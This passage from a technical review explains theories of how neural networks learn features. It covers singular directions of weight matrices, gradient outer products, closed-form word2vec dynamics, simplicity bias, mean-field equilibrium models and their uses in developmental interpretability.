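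When the eigenvalues are unequal, the component along the direction with the larger eigenvalue grows faster, but the ratio of the two components often changes too slowly to matter. With eigenvalues of 2 and 1.8, the ratio changes by a factor of only 1.6 while the component along v₁ grows a hundredfold. For the ratio to change tenfold, that component would have to grow by a factor of about ten billion.

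Someone who examines the neurons one at a time could therefore find no clear meaning in most of them, even though the weights lie almost entirely in a meaningful plane. The leading singular vectors of W recover the plane, but they do not recover v₁ and v₂ when the eigenvalues are equal, because any two perpendicular axes in the plane describe it equally well.

Larger networks also seem to concentrate what they learn in the leading singular directions. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Deleting the weaker half of the singular directions in every weight matrix except the last, without retraining, left performance close to that of the full network. But networks trained from different starting weights did not share their leading directions.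 This does not contradict the formula, because the comparison required directions to match on both the input side and the neuron side of each matrix, and the neuron side is random in the theory too.

Demir and Doğan found large singular values outside the target's directions, and these made generalisation worse, so a large singular value does not prove that a direction matters for the task.

The subspace may also become compact only after the network has learned the task. Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, counted how many singular directions a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic needs to keep its outputs within 10%. The count fell from at least a quarter of the available directions to about a tenth during the transition to generalisation. But effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry the weights, fell most steeply about 900 steps after test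 accuracy reached 95%. Limiting the rank of the embedding from the start stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising, so low rank looks like a result of grokking rather than its cause.

### Evidence that single neurons are readable

Results from a large language model suggest that single neurons can be much easier to interpret than the formula implies. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its expert-layer neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role whose effects far outweighed those of the others.

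Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles the text that activates a neuron most strongly. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description recovered 73% of the restorable damage from deleting the neuron, but only where the neuron fires strongly. They also found some neurons with several distinct roles.

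In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misinterpreted the early evidence that neurons are unreadable. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis.

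These findings are consistent with the formula, which covers only the start of training and only the force from C. Later forces can separate the mixtures. In Ren and Lee's model, the higher-degree parts of the target do this, and in modular addition, competition between frequencies does. The formula therefore explains why neurons can be mixtures, but it cannot predict how many remain mixtures at the end of training.

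### Weights and input gradients

The singular vectors of W show where the weights are large, which need not be where the output is sensitive. The gradient of the output with respect to the input measures that sensitivity directly. For a two-layer network it is

∇f(x) = Wᵀb(x), where b_i(x) = a_i σ'(w_i·x).

Multiplying this gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the data gives the average gradient outer product,

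E[∇f ∇fᵀ] = WᵀBW, where B = E[bbᵀ].

Its leading eigenvectors are the input directions to which the output responds most strongly. Researchers had noticed that in trained networks this matrix resembles WᵀW, which one can compute without any data. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain the resemblance. The two matrices differ only by the factor B, so they match when B is large for the same combinations of neurons as W. Training tends to bring this about, because the exact equation for the hidden weights is

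Ẇ = E[r b(x) xᵀ].

Each update to W is built from the same vectors b(x) that make up B. At the start, the residual r is close to the label y, so the first change in W depends only on the data and the starting weights. Beaglehole and colleagues use this to express the early alignment in terms of simple statistics of the inputs and labels, and prove that the alignment occurs in certain high-dimensional settings.

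The change is clearest in a linear network. With 100 inputs and many more neurons, WᵀW is nearly proportional to the identity at the start, while the gradient matrix has rank one. If each matrix is treated as a long vector, the cosine between them is 1/√100 = 0.1. Once E[yx] has aligned all the hidden weights with one direction β, both matrices are proportional to ββᵀ and the cosine is one.

Differences between the two matrices are also informative. For example, a neuron with large hidden weights but an output weight of zero contributes to WᵀW but not to the gradients. Someone who looked only at W would count its direction as a feature, even though the neuron doesn't affect the network's output.

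### Word embeddings in closed form

For word2vec-like language models, researchers can calculate the learned directions from the text alone. Word2vec gives each word a vector and trains the vectors so that words that appear near each other tend to have vectors with a large inner product. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaces word2vec's loss with a Taylor expansion around zero weights.

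Let P_ij be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of words i and j, and let P_i and P_j be their separate frequencies. In the expanded loss, the best inner product for the pair is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j)).

The entry of the matrix M for a pair of words is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they appear together three times as often, and −2 if they never do. If the loss gives every pair equal weight, training factorises M. Training then follows the same equations as a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, so each direction again follows a logistic curve and the model learns the strongest directions first.

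Karkada and colleagues found that the simplified model closely resembled word2vec during training and on later tasks. On Wikipedia text, each leading direction corresponded to a recognisable topic. They also used the theory to follow how the model develops the more abstract directions that let it complete analogies by adding vectors.

Although the eigenvectors of M have a meaning, the individual coordinates of the word vectors generally do not. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, and the random starting weights determine the rotation.

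This is the closest the theory comes to predicting features in real text before training. However, word2vec has no hidden nonlinearity and ignores word order, so pair counts contain all the information it can use. A modern language model also has to use word order and wider context.

### Easy cues that block harder ones

Early learning can also prevent later learning. The residual, which is the difference between the labels and the network's output, drives all training. Once the network fits the labels perfectly using one cue, no gradient remains for learning the others.

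Let the labels be +1 or −1, let x₁ = y, and let x₂ and x₃ be random signs whose product is also y. Either x₁ alone or the product x₂x₃ then predicts every label. Take two neurons with output weights of opposite sign, all weights initially of size 0.01, and c₁ = c₂ = 1. The linear force from x₁ grows exponentially, and the network has almost fitted the labels by about t = 6. If we ignore smaller interactions, the weights on x₂ and x₃ have at most doubled by then, and they stay small because almost no residual is left. Without x₁, the network would have learned the product at about t = 100.

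The network eventually learned both parts of the earlier target, 0.5x₁ + (x₂² − 1), because each accounted for some of the target that the other did not. Here the second cue is redundant on the training data and matters only if the first one later fails.

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built an image version of this problem. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs 1 with a truck. The trained networks relied entirely on the digits, and replacing the photographs did not change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not help.

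Yunis returned to this test with a four-layer network and used the network's singular vectors to force it to learn something else. After each round of training, he took the three leading input directions of every weight matrix, restarted from new random weights and prevented the network from using those directions again. In the first rounds, swapping the digits between the classes produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced more than 60% error. A network trained with Muon, the optimiser that raises weak directions to the level of strong ones, still did not use the photographs.

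This supports the idea that leading singular directions contain the cues a network relies on. But the later networks were less accurate on new images, because photographs are harder to classify and the method had by then removed most of the information about the digits.

The method also failed to scale. Yunis trained groups of ten image networks on ImageNet and tested how well their combined features could classify the images of CIFAR-100. Networks trained with barred directions reached 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. He suspects that each new network found the same features in a different arrangement of neurons. Penalising similar activations raised accuracy to 35.7%, but the same penalty brought no gain in small language models, whose activations became less similar while their predictions stayed much the same.

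The image networks in these tests have several layers and start from weights of ordinary size. The tests therefore show that networks ignore harder cues, but not that the early dynamics of small weights are the reason.

### Theories of where training ends

Another group of theories describes only the end of training. They assume that gradient descent, with weight decay and added random noise, runs for so long that the starting weights no longer matter. The weights then follow a Bayesian posterior, in which the probability of any set of weights falls exponentially with the loss plus a penalty on large weights.

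Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, simplify the posterior of a two-layer network by letting each neuron respond only to the average output of the others. A neuron's probability then increases with a E[rσ(w·x)], the same utility whose gradient small neurons follow early in training. In this equilibrium theory, penalties on large weights and activations counteract that increase. The weights stay equally spread over all input directions when there is too little data or too much noise, but past a critical point they abruptly favour the relevant directions.

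In one test, a network of 512 ReLU neurons learned the product of four of its 35 inputs, each a random sign. After the transition, only nine neurons correlated strongly with the target, and only these had large weights on the four relevant inputs. The simple theory predicted roughly when the transition occurred but greatly underestimated how much the test error then fell, because it treats all neurons as samples from the same distribution. Allowing each input coordinate to have its own typical weight size corrected most of this underestimate. The correction suits targets that depend on a few coordinates, and Göring and colleagues do not claim that it works for other targets.

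The transition came between 100 and 1,000 training examples. The leap rule for single-pass training gives about 35³, or 43,000, ignoring constants. The two figures apply to different kinds of training, since noisy training on a fixed data set reuses its examples and can run for a very long time. An equilibrium theory predicts which features the network ends up with, but not when it finds them or whether it does so within a practical training time. In the three-point ReLU example, gradient flow never reaches the exact fit, whereas an equilibrium with little noise and weak weight decay would favour it. Göring and colleagues leave the connection to training dynamics open.

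*A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Mainali, 2026) explains a related model by Rubin and collaborators, in which the target depends on one direction. At the transition, some neurons align with that direction, and the covariance of the hidden weights gains a rank-one term along it. Early training driven by E[yx] would leave the same pattern in the weights, so the learned subspace alone is not enough to tell which of the two theories describes a given network.

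### Uses in interpretability and safety research

Developmental interpretability studies how structures form during training instead of examining only the finished network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research needs much more of this. They set three increasingly difficult goals: predicting a model's properties from its training setup, correcting training that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the desired properties.

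Biderman and colleagues give an example of how the finished network can mislead. Some neurons in image networks respond to a single class, so they looked like natural units of interpretation, but later work found that they harm performance and are left over from early training. Biderman and colleagues also point out that some popular interpretability methods produce plausible features even in untrained networks, so it is necessary to compare the trained weights W with the initial weights W(0).

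PIRAMID, a research group that applies statistical physics to interpretability and AI safety, wants to extend mean-field theory to the structure of the hidden layer, including the covariance between neurons. Its plans also draw on silent alignment, during which monitoring the loss alone would not reveal that the network is learning features. The group suggests that its most safety-relevant target may be the gap between when a network acquires a feature and when that feature affects its behaviour.

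A detector based on this gap is still only planned, and it would work only if the gap exists in practical networks. The evidence for that is weak. Yunis found that neighbouring layers of larger networks were not aligned at the start of training, and that a weak alignment appeared early and then faded.

The tangent kernel offered a more developed tool. For a given set of inputs, the kernel is a matrix, and each of its eigenvectors assigns one number to every input. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) reports that the leading eigenvectors matched the known features in two toy models, one of them trained on modular addition. A later version of the paper adds a small transformer and the language model Gemma-3-270M. According to PIRAMID, the eigenvectors in the language model matched separately defined grammatical features better than the principal components of the activations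 did.

The next step was to test whether the success with modular addition would generalise. In *Progress Report*, Lin (2026) chose two observations to test with mean-field theory: the kernel's spectrum developed a gap after the network had learned the features, and the eigenvectors rotated towards those features during learning. The work included a new analysis of the training dynamics. In November 2026, Lin announced that the programme was giving lower priority to using the kernel to find features.

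Apart from Lin's analysis, the linear theory gives a reason for caution about reading learned features from the kernel's leading eigenvector. After alignment, the kernel of a linear network with one output and balanced weights is only twice as large along the learned direction β as along any other. If the inputs have variance 1 along β and 3 along an unrelated direction, the corresponding eigenvalues are in the ratio 2 to 3, so the leading eigenvector reflects the unrelated direction even though the network has learned β perfectly.

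### What remains unproven for large language models

Researchers have not derived the features of a large language model from the statistics of its training text, nor used the small-time expansion to predict when a particular feature will appear. The closed-form results for word2vec do not extend to attention or many nonlinear layers. Large models also start from ordinary weights and train with optimisers such as AdamW and Muon, which can change the order of learning.

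Some observations fit the general picture. Biderman and colleagues report that language models across sizes and architectures learn the frequencies of single words before those of longer sequences, the order noted earlier. They also describe work in which researchers separated the examples by type and found abrupt gains in particular skills that were not visible in the smooth overall loss curve. Many small steps blended together would produce such a curve, but this does not show that the steps are escapes from saddle points.

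Frequency could be a simpler explanation for the order. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data often happen to be simple. To separate the two explanations in a language model, researchers would need training text in which some complex patterns are more common than simple ones.
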